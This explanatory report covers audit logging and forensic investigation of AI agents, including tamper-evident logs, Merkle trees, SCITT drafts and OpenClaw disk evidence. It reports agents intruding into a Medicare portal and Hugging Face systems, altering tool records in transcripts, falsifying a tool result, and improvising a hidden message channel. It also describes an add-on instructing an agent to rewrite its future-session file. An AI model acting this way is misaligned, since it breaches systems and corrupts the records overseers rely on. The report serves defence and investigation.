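Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. For example, a log without approvals can't show whether the agent followed or broke the rule "ask the user before sending". Saving what the approver saw would also help, since people can only approve what the screen showed them.

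Text that an agent saves in memory for later runs can carry a problem into those runs. In a scan of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, Nian and colleagues found an add-on with instructions for the agent to modify a file that influences its behaviour in future sessions. If the deployer logs only the current run, an investigator will see the agent follow an instruction but not where it came from. Each memory entry should therefore record which run wrote it, where its content came from and what text it replaced.

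In a report on managing the risks of agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also propose logging rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. A harness can save a rejected plan because the plan is text, but it can't observe influence. It can observe only that the information was in the model's input and what the model generated next.

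#### What a scan of public projects found

Nian and colleagues cite a report from Agent Audit, a program that examines source code without running it, as evidence that agents are hard to audit. The program scanned six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which both write software. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them (44%) critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

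None of this tested whether the projects kept good logs. The paper argues that security is a prerequisite for trustworthy records, and calls the findings a proxy. The link is loose, because a tool can run a dangerous command and still log it perfectly. Also, only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw and automatically classed 615 as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its add-ons. The people who wrote the paper also built the scanner, as they acknowledge. Their results are a reason to worry about the projects' security, but they don't establish how much an investigator could reconstruct from the projects' records.

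### Where to capture them

The easiest way for a deployer to record an agent's actions is to have the agent keep a diary. The diary may be easy to read, but it consists of self-reports and the agent can rewrite it. The harness is a better place to keep the record because it has the model's full input and ordinary code, not the agent, writes its log.

But if the harness runs in the same sandbox as the agent's commands, an agent with enough access can change the harness log or the results that go into it. In July, agents altered tool records in at least 96 transcripts. To protect evidence from this kind of tampering, a deployer needs a recorder on a separate machine, under an account for which the agent has no credentials. Bengio and colleagues similarly recommend that monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reporting.

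One suitable place to record a tool call is between the model that requests it and the tool that runs it. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program they built to intercept each call there. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and saves a signed record of the arguments, the output and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was under about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a weak objection to recording there. Aegis identifies the program that made the call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

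Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a more thorough arrangement in *HANSARD*. They assume that the sources of the record are themselves suspect, because the agents under investigation and part of the logging software may both be compromised. Their design, also called HANSARD, places recorders at five points that an agent can't avoid if it is to act. The examples below come from an invented assistant that tidies a shared folder.

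| Capture point | What its recorder would save in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Call to the model | The complete input that preceded the request to delete a file |
| Tool call | The delete request and the storage service's reply |
| Message between agents | "Leave anything signed", sent by a planning agent to a second agent |
| Write to memory | "This user wants drafts removed after a year" |
| Delegation | The planning agent's grant of access to the folder |

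The recorders are not AI agents, so instructions hidden in the text they save can't steer them. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware and number the entries on each channel, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. They also label each piece of the model's input with its source as it arrives, and the agent can't change the label later. In a case like EchoLeak, the labels would distinguish the user's words from an attacker's email without anyone having to infer it from the text.

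Nobody has shown that HANSARD works. Sardianos and colleagues call it an architecture, not a system, and leave open whether recording at all five points is practical at production scale. The timing results for Aegis are encouraging for tool calls but cover only one of the five points.

More recorders of the same kind would still miss some effects. An agent may use a permitted tool call to start a script that then sends hundreds of requests. The recorder at the tool call saves the command but may capture none of the requests. Sardianos and colleagues concede that an effect through an unrecorded channel leaves no gap in the numbering, since no entry was expected. The package server that the July agents used as a message board was such a channel. A deployer whose agents can run their own code therefore also needs a recorder at the network boundary.

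### Stating in advance what the records can answer

HANSARD's other main proposal costs much less. Before the system starts work, the deployer signs and publishes a readiness profile, which sets out what its records will later be able to answer. The profile lists the channels that the system records and the known ones that it doesn't. It also says what the deployer will save for replay, which warning signs will trigger human review, how long it will keep each kind of record and what it will share with other organisations. An invented profile for the folder assistant might include:

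- **Recorded:** every model call, storage request and approval by an employee.
- **Not recorded:** changes that employees make by hand, and actions of the cleanup script that shares the assistant's account.
- **Replay:** model version, settings and tool results saved; the provider does not let customers fix the random seed.
- **Kept:** full text for six months.
- **Able to answer:** whether the assistant sent a request to delete a file.
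- **Unable to answer:** whether the cleanup script deleted it.

After an incident, such a statement shows whether absent evidence has gone missing or the deployer never planned to collect it. If the deployer committed in the profile to recording approvals and the log has none, the deployer needs to explain why. The profile could also prompt an improvement before anything goes wrong, since anyone who reads the last line might ask for the script to have its own account.

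Nian and colleagues propose a similar but simpler document, the Auditability Card. It covers which actions and phases of a run the system records, which policies someone could check from the record, how far back they could trace responsibility, what protects the entries, and what happens when logs are missing. Aegis, for example, has no way to recover missing logs and depends on outside evidence. A small deployer could complete the card in an afternoon.

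Sardianos and colleagues go further and limit what investigators can conclude according to what was prepared in advance. Without protected recording, they treat every later finding as only a hypothesis. Claims about causes require protected recording and arrangements for replay, and claims that name a responsible party also require matching records from independent organisations. These limits would discourage overconfident accusations, but the first is too strict. Agents could alter the July transcripts, so findings from them would count only as hypotheses, yet the transcripts matched Hugging Face's and OpenAI's other evidence closely enough to establish much of the sequence of events. Also, a profile can list only the channels its author knows about. OpenAI had not set up the package server for agents to exchange messages, so a profile written in June would probably have left it out.

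### Joining records from several components

Complete records are of limited use if nobody can match an entry in one to an entry in another. The usual tool is a trace, whose shared identifier each program passes on with its request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products accept, builds traces from units called spans. Each span describes one operation, with its start and end times, its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it, and the trace identifier that they all share. In the invented folder case, the spans might form this chain:

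> employee's request → model call → delete tool → request to storage service

If the delete tool retries, each attempt should get its own span, or two requests will look like one. If the storage company ignores the identifier, the trace ends at the company's boundary, and an investigator has to match the two sets of records by time and file name. Many deployers keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Sampling is reasonable for measuring speed, but if a deployer keeps one trace in 100, there is a 99% chance that the one an investigator needs is gone.

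OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to fields such as the model requested, the model that replied, the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and the tool used, so an investigator can search logs from two vendors with the same query. In the versions published by 2025, however, recording the text of prompts and replies was optional and off by default, so a deployer could follow the conventions and still have no record of what the model received.

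The protocols that connect agents also provide little support for record-keeping. According to Sardianos and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools, has no built-in audit function, and the Agent2Agent protocol offers only an identifier for matching messages. Bengio and colleagues assign the job of keeping records coherent across agents and organisations to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among agents. That works when the organisations have agreed to cooperate, but a website that an agent attacks has no such agreement. Signing outgoing traffic partly addresses this. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that any site can verify where they came from. But an agent that found its own route to the internet would probably bypass the signing.

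#### One action as a provenance graph

A trace shows which operation started which, but not what each one relied on. Provenance graphs add this. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes events with three kinds of item. An entity is a thing such as a file or message, an activity is something that happens over time, and an agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, including a person. (PROV's "agent" is therefore broader than an AI agent.) Suppose, in an invented variant of the deletion case, that the assistant really does delete the file. The graph would include these links, with PROV's own names for the relations in the middle column:

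| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Model call 4 | used | Employee's message |
| Model call 4 | used | Folder listing |
| Delete request | wasGeneratedBy | Model call 4 |
| Deletion | used | Delete request |
| budget-old.xlsx | wasInvalidatedBy | Deletion |
| Deletion | wasAssociatedWith | Assistant |
| Assistant | actedOnBehalfOf | Employee |

An investigator can start from the missing file and follow the links back to the deletion, the request, the model call and the two texts in the model's input. If the folder listing was out of date, the graph shows which deletions came after a model call that used the listing. The last link leads from the software to a person, but it doesn't establish that she wanted this particular file deleted.

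The graph should also store the record behind each link, because the link is only as reliable as that record. The storage service's log can support the link between the file and the deletion. The assistant's later sentence "I have deleted budget-old.xlsx" should be stored as another text that a model call generated, with no link to the file. Sardianos and colleagues, whose graph follows PROV's vocabulary, treat agents' explanations in the same way. "Used" means only that a text was available to the model, not that it changed the output, so with thousands of texts in a shared context, nearly everything becomes a possible cause of everything later.

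PROV-AGENT, a 2025 research proposal, extends the standard with specific types for AI agents, model calls, prompts, responses and tool runs. With these types, deployers would not each have to invent their own, and two companies' graphs would be easier to merge, though any link that neither company recorded would still be missing.

### How long to keep the records

People may not need a record until months after it was made, as the Medicare intrusion shows. The agent entered the statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI notified Services Australia 84 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Prime Minister Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

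If Services Australia kept the portal's logs for 30 days, the relevant entries disappeared on 18 July. OpenAI did not learn of the intrusion until August, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. With a 90-day limit, the entries would have lasted until 16 September, six days after the email and one day after the agency reported the matter to Australia's cyber security centre. The government's announcement came on 24 September, 98 days after the intrusion. Albanese warned in it that the agent's activity might have affected three other government websites, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). If the operators of those websites first learned of this from the announcement, they would have needed logs more than three months old.

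A retention period has to cover the sum of several delays. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened, and took at least another 29 days to notify Services Australia. The recipient then has to read the message, understand it and stop the automatic deletion of its logs. OpenAI's own records evidently survived until August, but they cannot fully replace the victim's. Asianet Newsable reports that the agent also wrote files onto an internal server, and Services Australia would want its own logs to find out what those files were and whether anyone had opened them.

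Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation becomes necessary. This suits the party that discovers the incident, but a victim that hasn't noticed it has no reason to extend storage and will keep its logs only for the default period. Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. The Medicare agent was researching public health spending, which sounds harmless, so a rule based on the task's subject would probably have missed it. A rule based on what the agent could do, such as reach the internet, would have done better.

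One case isn't enough to determine how long records should be kept. The Hugging Face attack took about a week to trace to OpenAI, but the earliest event in OpenAI's table happened 91 days before OpenAI made the connection. Keeping records for six months would have covered all these delays, and six months is also the minimum in the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

#### What storage costs

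A hypothetical company runs its agents 10,000 times a day, and each run involves 2 million tokens of text. At about 4 bytes a token, each run takes up 8 megabytes, so the records total 80 gigabytes a day and about 14.6 terabytes in six months. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the full six months costs about $290 a month, which is trivial for a company of this size.

The estimate assumes that the deployer saves each piece of text once. A harness normally sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step, so a recorder that saves every input in full stores the early messages many times. If a run has 100 steps of equal length and the harness never shortens the context, the recorder saves the first step's text 100 times, the second step's 99 times, and so on. The total is about 50 times the original amount of text. Screenshots add to this, and the last column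 assumes 100 per run at half a megabyte each.

| Kept for | Each text saved once | Full input saved at every step | Screenshots, in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.4 TB | 121 TB | 15 TB |
| 84 days | 6.7 TB | 339 TB | 42 TB |
| Six months | 14.6 TB | 737 TB | 91 TB |

A deployer can avoid most of the repetition by storing each piece of text once and, for each model call, saving an ordered list of the pieces in its input. The list has to exactly match what the harness sent, including any summary that replaced earlier messages. Otherwise the investigator will reconstruct an input that the model never received.

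### The case for keeping less

Because storage is so cheap, the serious objections to keeping records for a long time concern what they contain. An agent's full input may include customers' letters, medical details, passwords and the private messages of people who never agreed to use the agent. The longer a company keeps this material, the more a thief can take. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs need separate protection because they hold users' inputs and the details of tool calls, which makes them a target. European data protection law also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that complete audit records can conflict with this principle, but do not establish which privacy measures would leave a record good enough for an audit.

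Trade secrets such as system prompts, harness code and training details may be valuable to competitors, so a developer may prefer that no copy reaches a court or regulator. Ezell and colleagues propose controlled access, such as letting investigators examine the model on the developer's premises. This protects the secret and preserves the evidence, but the public has to trust the few people who saw it. Uncertainty about liability can also discourage record-keeping, since a company that documents an incident thoroughly may be creating evidence against itself.

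Under a zero-retention contract, the model provider stores nothing by default. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on this, but its own harness log becomes the only copy of what the model received and produced. If it doesn't keep that log either, an investigator has little beyond what the tools recorded. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that providers restrict who qualifies for zero retention, which could at least reduce misuse.

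Less drastic measures keep part of the evidence. A deployer can replace each name or file with a consistent code, so that "budget-old.xlsx" becomes "file 412" in every log. An investigator can still follow the file from request to deletion, and only a few people need access to the list that links codes to names. Replacing every file name with the same word would protect privacy a little better but make the deletion impossible to trace. Encrypting the text and restricting access to the key preserves more evidence, but the deployer has to guard the key for as long as the text matters.

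Deployers can also keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. Times, identifiers, tool names and approvals take up little space and usually reveal less than the full text, although a list of who used a health service and when is itself sensitive. Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping only a commitment for the longest period. A commitment is a short digital fingerprint that the deployer calculates from a record and publishes without disclosing the text. At 32 bytes per run, a year of the invented deployer's fingerprints would take up about 117 megabytes. If a customer produces its own copy of a transcript three years later, anyone can check whether it matches the fingerprint, but if nobody has kept a copy, the fingerprint shows only that a record once existed.

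## Making changed or missing entries detectable

The fingerprint that a deployer publishes for a record is usually a hash, a short string computed from the record's text (32 bytes for SHA-256, a widely used hash function). The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A recorder can protect a whole log by computing each entry's hash from both the entry and the previous entry's hash.

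### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. The log and hashes below are invented, and the hashes have only four characters to save space. The last column shows the hashes that result if an administrator changes "delete" to "read" in entry 2.

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
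| 1 | 13:55 list folder | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 13:58 delete budget-old.xlsx | a94f | 03d8 |
| 3 | 14:01 read notes.docx | 5b20 | e671 |
| 4 | 14:03 list folder | d8c3 | 19fa |

If the administrator edits only the text, anyone who recalculates entry 2's hash gets 03d8, while the log still has a94f. If she replaces that hash as well, entry 3's hash no longer matches, because the recorder calculated it from a94f. She has to replace every later hash to hide the edit.

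Someone who controls the whole log can easily rewrite the hash chain. The hashing method is public, a laptop can calculate millions of hashes a second, and the rewritten chain passes every internal check. Signatures don't help if that person also controls the signing key, since they can sign the new version.

Keeping a copy of the last hash outside her reach does help. Suppose that at 14:05 the storage company sent the employer a signed summary giving the number of entries (four) and the last hash (d8c3). The employer can't read the entries from the summary, but can later tell that a log whose fourth hash is 19fa is not the log that existed at 14:05. The signature prevents the company from claiming that the employer made up the summary.

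Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records from 0 to 3, where 0 means no protection, 1 means append-only, 2 means hash-chained and 3 means signed. Aegis, their program for intercepting tool calls, signs and chains its records, so it scores 3. But the scale has no grade for logs with a summary held by an outside party, so a log can score 3 even if its operator holds the signing key and could rewrite the whole log.

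A summary protects only the entries that came before it. If the company sends one every hour, an insider has up to an hour to rewrite new entries undetected. A summary also can't restore a log that the administrator has destroyed.

Some machines can't send summaries often. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for devices such as electronic wallets, which connect to a bank's computer only now and then. The wallet and the bank share a secret key at the start. The wallet uses the key to authenticate an entry, replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one:

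> key 2 = hash(key 1), key 3 = hash(key 2), and so on

Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds key 501 and can't forge entries 1 to 500. The intruder can delete some of them but can't write valid replacements. The bank still has the first key, from which it can derive all the others and find the damage at the next connection. (If the intruder arrives after the wallet writes entry 500 but before it erases the key, that entry is exposed too.)

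From entry 501 on, the intruder can write anything in the log, which Schneier and Kelsey consider the main limitation of their scheme. A careful intruder could leave the old entries alone, keep writing normal ones, and then write entries that show a false attack hours after the real one. They also point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection doesn't need the scheme, because it can send each entry to a safe place immediately. Most agents run on machines like that. The scheme also assumes a trustworthy period before the takeover, but an agent that shares a sandbox with its log might tamper with the log from its first step.

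Another of their ideas, which suits agents better, is for two machines to exchange their latest hashes from time to time and for each to write the other's into its own log. After an exchange, an intruder who wanted to rewrite one log would have to rewrite the other as well, which is hard if the machines belong to different companies.

### Proving one entry out of a million

A hash chain is slow to check. To prove that entry 2 belongs to a log of a million entries, the operator has to supply the rest of the chain so that the reader can recalculate the last hash. A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains it with four records:

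```
          H
        /   \
      C       G
     / \     / \
    A   B   D   F
    1   2   3   4
```

A, B, D and F are the hashes of the four records. C is the hash of A and B together, G is the hash of D and F, and H, the tree head, is the hash of C and G. A change to any record changes H, so an outsider can keep H as the summary.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 2, the operator supplies the record along with A and G. The reader calculates B from the record, C from A and B, and H from C and G, then compares the result with the H on file. The reader doesn't need to see the other three records, which matters if they contain someone else's private messages.

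The proof needs two hashes for a log of four records, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million is slightly less than 2 to the power of 20, so the proof for a log of a million records needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on 80 million events. Proving that a random event was in the log took 3 kilobytes of data, and they estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

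Their main contribution was an efficient consistency proof, which shows that a log has only grown since an earlier summary. Suppose the log above has eight records the next day, and J is the hash that covers records 5 to 8. The new tree head is the hash of H and J. The operator supplies J, and a reader who kept H hashes it with J and compares the result with the new head. If someone changed record 2 overnight, the two will not match. Logs of other sizes can need more hashes, but at most 21 for a million entries.

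Merkle trees also allow a company to delete expired records openly. The company can remove a record's text but keep its hash, and the proofs for other records still work. Crosby and Wallach extend this by labelling records with attributes that become part of the tree. The company can then prove that it deleted only records that the agreed rules allowed it to. This would let an investigator distinguish ordinary expiry from a deletion disguised as expiry.

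### Detecting missing entries

Hashes protect integrity but not completeness, so the entries are usually numbered as well. If an investigator finds entries 1041, 1042 and 1044, then 1043 is missing. The recorder has to include the number in the text it hashes, or an insider could renumber 1044.

A gap in the numbering needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove that anyone deleted an entry. A recorder may crash after it assigns a number and before it saves the entry, and many databases skip a number when they cancel a transaction. Sardianos and colleagues want the recording software to raise an alarm as soon as entry 1044 arrives without entry 1043. Someone can then check whether the recorder crashed, which may no longer be possible six months later.

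Sequence numbers don't reveal whether entries are missing from the end of a log. If the last entry is 1042, the agent may have stopped there or someone may have deleted later entries. Schneier and Kelsey's design finishes each log with a closing entry, which an intruder can't forge at an earlier position, so a log without one is suspicious. A service that never stops has no closing entry, but the recorder can write an entry every minute even when nothing happens. An outside summary that includes the number of entries also exposes a later deletion.

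Gaps in a numbered sequence reveal discarded requests only if the requests are numbered before they are filtered. For example, a harness might discard requests that it classes as routine and number the rest. If it wrongly discarded a delete request, the sequence would have no gap, but there would be one if the tool had numbered its requests before the harness filtered them.

Numbering can't cover unrecorded channels, such as the July agents' message board, so Sardianos and colleagues claim completeness only for the channels that a system records. An investigator should limit findings in the same way. Numbered records can support the finding that no entry is missing from the storage requests between 14:00 and 14:10, but not the finding that the agent did nothing else.

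### Two versions of one log

The operator of a log can also keep two versions and show them to different readers, which is called equivocation. In another invented case, an assistant's vendor gives the employer a log that contains a deletion at 13:58 and gives the storage company a log without it. Each version has its own tree head, and every proof that either reader requests is valid.

The readers can discover this only by comparing tree heads. If the vendor signed two different heads for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that it presented two versions of the log. If one log is longer, the readers can ask the vendor for a consistency proof between the two heads, which it won't be able to produce.

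Witnesses are parties that collect and compare tree heads. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever adds an event to the log immediately passes the new head to auditors, who exchange heads with one another. Each head needs only one auditor to check it, but at least one auditor has to be incorruptible. Crosby and Wallach say that a log is not tamper-evident, however good its mathematics, if the operator knows that nobody will audit an entry.

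Certificate Transparency uses these methods to protect websites. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site, but the companies that issue certificates sometimes issue one to the wrong person. These companies submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested. Browsers can refuse any certificate that lacks proof of submission, so issuers have a strong reason to take part.

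This would be harder to do for agents. A site's owner knows which certificates it requested and can search the logs, whereas agents' records contain private text that few outsiders are allowed to read. Often nobody outside the deployer knows what the agent was supposed to do. The browsers' rule would be easier to copy. A storage service could refuse any delete request that comes without proof of an entry in a log. But this would work only for services that demand the proof, and servers that agents break into usually don't demand it.

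### Standards and systems for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has generalised Certificate Transparency as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, and the IETF published it on its standards track in June. An issuer signs a statement, for example about a software release. A transparency service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its registration policy, then adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof that anyone can check without contacting the service. If the content is sensitive, the issuer can register only its hash.

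Birkholz and colleagues warn that a log may not record statements in the order issuers made them, so investigators can't treat the log's order as a timeline of events. Also, if someone steals a service's signing key, the service can roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. Receipts issued between that point and the rollback would then be weak evidence.

The examples in the SCITT document all come from software supply chains. Several proposals would adapt the design to agents, but as of 7 October 2026 none is a standard. They are Internet-Drafts, which the IETF treats as work in progress and which expire after six months unless someone renews them.

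- The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft from February, defines a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning that SCITT services could accept. A second version carries the full title, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*.
- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, defines a signed record for each important action. The draft argues that operators can alter the logs they control, so an independent party should hold the records. It expires on 15 October.
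- Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes chained receipts that give the action, the person or organisation behind it, the policy and the verdict. Registering them is meant to expose both conflicting versions and a cut at the end of the log. This draft expires on 25 December.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, combine SCITT with other IETF standards, so that auditors can follow an agent's changing authorisation across organisations. They revised the draft in September, and it expires on 11 March 2027.

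*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for an IETF session, includes a draft charter for a working group on the subject. Deployers can use SCITT today, but those that adopt an agent format now may have to convert their records later.

#### Trusted hardware

Kuehlewind and Birkholz use SCITT to make a record's existence undeniable and remote attestation to show where the record came from. In remote attestation, protected hardware signs measurements of the software on a machine, so an outsider can check which recorder was running. HANSARD's recorders keep their signing keys in similar hardware. If the hardware signs each position in the log only once, even an administrator can't sign a rewritten history. The administrator can still switch the machine off, withhold an event before it reaches the recorder, or supply a false one.

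Crosby and Wallach discuss trusted hardware as an alternative to auditing, but they prefer proofs that outsiders can check, because the hardware would have to withstand an attacker with complete physical access. A deployer that runs its own servers has that access, so the hardware protects better against an agent or a remote intruder than against a deployer that wants to hide what its agent did.

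#### Measured costs

The calculations take little computing time. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing, so signatures took about five sixths of the time. Signing entries in batches can save most of that time, but new entries then stay unprotected for longer. A company that runs agents 10,000 times a day, with 100 tool calls per run, produces about 12 calls a second on average, far below what the prototype could handle in 2009.

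Measurements on systems built for agents are similarly encouraging but less complete. Aegis adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, but this includes examining the call and applying the policy as well as protecting the record. Tallam reports that a prototype of the five-plane architecture decides whether to permit an action in under ten microseconds, and that its tamper-evidence worked as designed. That time covers only the decision, and the full system has yet to be tested with live agents. None of these figures includes the work of finding outside organisations to hold and compare the summaries, which is probably harder.

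### What an unaltered entry proves

According to Birkholz and colleagues, registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. Issuers can register false statements, by mistake or on purpose, and can leave some out. Kelsey similarly warned, in a mailing-list message quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that logs of his own design work only if the machine is honest when it writes the entries. The description of the format for agent conversations in slides for the IETF's 125th meeting, "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior", is therefore far too strong.

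In the invented case at the start, a hash chain would have preserved the sentence "I have deleted budget-old.xlsx" whether or not the agent had deleted anything. In July, an agent falsified a tool result before the harness saved it, and a hash chain would also have preserved that false result.

Even so, it helps to commit each party to its record early. Once an outside party holds a summary, the assistant's vendor can't add the sentence after the dispute begins, or reword it after reading the storage company's log. This supports the best reply to the objection, which is that if the harness, the tool and the storage service each keep a protected log, a false entry in one will contradict the others, and nobody can repair the contradiction afterwards. Sardianos and colleagues accept that one organisation can't defeat a dishonest recorder in its own systems, so they try to ensure that the recorder's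 false entries at least conflict with another organisation's records.

The reply fails when the recorders rely on the same false information. If an agent deletes a file with an employee's stolen access token, the tool and the storage service may both log the employee's name, so their records agree but are wrong about who acted. The reply also fails if one attacker controls all the recorders, or if the companies that run them agree on a false story.

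Some events appear in only one system's logs. The network and the storage service can both log a delete request, but neither receives the model's full input. The model provider does receive it and could confirm the harness's copy, unless a zero-retention contract bars the provider from keeping the input.

Finally, someone has to notice the contradiction caused by a false entry among those caused by harmless errors. Suppose that retries, timeouts and clock errors produce a mismatch in 0.1% of the hypothetical company's million daily tool calls. A single false entry would then be one mismatch among about 1,000. An investigator who already knows which file disappeared can search for its name, but a company that hopes to catch false entries before anyone complains would have to explain all 1,000 mismatches.

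## Securing the evidence and building one timeline

When two records conflict, the evidence that would explain why may disappear within hours, so an investigator has to secure it before interpreting it. The investigator then has to put the surviving entries on one timeline, even though they come from machines whose clocks differ. Both tasks are routine in computer forensics. Agents make them harder because some evidence exists only while an agent is running, and because an agent can make hundreds of calls within seconds, according to SC Media's guidance on responding to agent incidents.

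### Collecting what disappears first

In guidelines published in 2002, the IETF advised investigators to collect the evidence that disappears soonest first, such as a computer's memory, and backups last. The same order works for investigating agents, but other companies hold some of the records. Investigators can't copy those directly, but they can request them on the first day.

| Collect | What destroys it | How to secure it |
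|---|---|---|
| The model's current input and the harness's memory | The next steps of the run, or the end of the process | Pause the process and copy its memory |
| The container (the isolated environment where the agent runs commands) | Automatic clean-up after the run | Save a snapshot before anyone restarts it |
| Temporary files and short-lived logs | A reboot, a restart of the agent or an age limit | Copy them to another machine |
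| Records at the model provider and other companies | Routine expiry, since these companies may not know about the incident | Ask them in writing to stop deletion |
| Transcripts, settings and stored memory on disk | Later runs of the agent and edits by users | Copy the whole disk |

One person can write to the provider while another copies the memory. It helps to give the provider the account, the run identifiers and the period in UTC, and to ask for written confirmation that deletion has stopped. If the provider keeps inputs for 30 days, two weeks of internal discussion use up almost half of that time.

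Memory can hold evidence that is never written to disk. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) summarises an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for running several agents together. AutoGen kept the agents' conversation only in memory, and the study's researchers could recover fragments of the model's responses for some tasks but not others.

SC Media lists the evidence to collect before the system changes further. Most of it is what a deployer should already be recording, but the list also includes the outputs and everything they triggered. Records of delegation and later effects are often on other machines, so even a perfect copy of the agent's machine may lack them.

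For every copy, the investigator should note its hash, who made it, when, and from which machine. Comparing the machine's clock with a reliable one takes only a few seconds, and the timeline may depend on that comparison.

### Stopping the agents or letting them run

Stopping an agent limits the harm but can destroy evidence, because a process loses its memory when it ends and many platforms then delete its container. Letting the agent run keeps both available, but each step may overwrite a file or push older text out of the model's input. An agent that can alter logs can also still do so while it runs.

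Security teams sometimes watch a human intruder for a while to learn how far the intrusion has spread. Waiting is riskier with agents because they work faster than the people watching them. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a run whose agents had improvised a message board. Two weeks later, agents working on the same benchmark were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Pausing an agent is usually better than ending its run or letting it continue. Linux can freeze every process in a container while preserving its memory, and virtual machine software can save a snapshot that includes memory. The investigator can then copy the evidence, cancel the agent's credentials and decide whether to end the run. Cancelling credentials while the agent is still running is worse, because the agent receives an error message and may look for another way to do its task. Outside the paused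 system, the model provider may still finish a call that is already under way, and other services may close their connections.

If harm is continuing and nobody can pause the agent quickly, someone should stop it and accept the loss of evidence. They also need to make sure they stop the right agent. SC Media warns that teams may restrict the wrong identity if they haven't confirmed the chain of delegation. It recommends tracing the chain backwards from the acting agent's credential to the person who first authorised the work, and suggests that deployers test whether they can produce the whole chain within two minutes for any credential in use. They probably can't do this for a shared credential, and cancelling one will also stop every other program that uses it.

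### What an OpenClaw agent leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert describe their work as the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, saved a disk image before and after each action, and compared the images to see which files had changed. They also read the source code. Almost everything specific to the agent was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory.

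| Question | Where to look | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask, and which tools did the agent call? | Session transcripts | They include text that the user may never have seen |
| What was the agent allowed to do? | The settings file and its backups | Backups show only roughly which settings applied at a given time |
| What had the agent stored about the user? | Plain-text memory files | The transcript omits edits that the user made directly |
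| Did it act without a request? | Scheduled jobs and their run histories | Some jobs have their own session files |
| Did it hand work to other agents? | A register of subagent runs | By default, entries may go about an hour after creation |
| What was the software doing at each moment? | Runtime logs in a temporary folder | OpenClaw deletes them after 24 hours |

OpenClaw deletes old runtime logs early in its launch, when its logging software starts. A user who tries to fix a problem by restarting the assistant two days later may therefore erase the log that would have explained it. When a user deletes a session, however, OpenClaw removes it from the index but only renames the transcript, so the text stays on the disk.

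OpenClaw gives every tool call an identifier and writes it in both the runtime log and the session transcript. If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, Gruber and Hilgert treat this as a possible sign that someone tampered with the transcript. For example, if the log has calls 17, 18 and 19 but the transcript has only 17 and 19, someone may have removed call 18, or the program may have crashed before saving it. Each transcript entry also refers to the entry before it, which can help distinguish these cases. If someone deleted an entry, the next one will point to an entry that doesn't exist, unless that person repaired the link.

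A mismatch between the transcript and the log is more informative than a match, because both files are on the same machine and an agent with its user's privileges can probably edit both. However, a call that appears in the transcript but not in the log may mean only that the 24 hours have passed.

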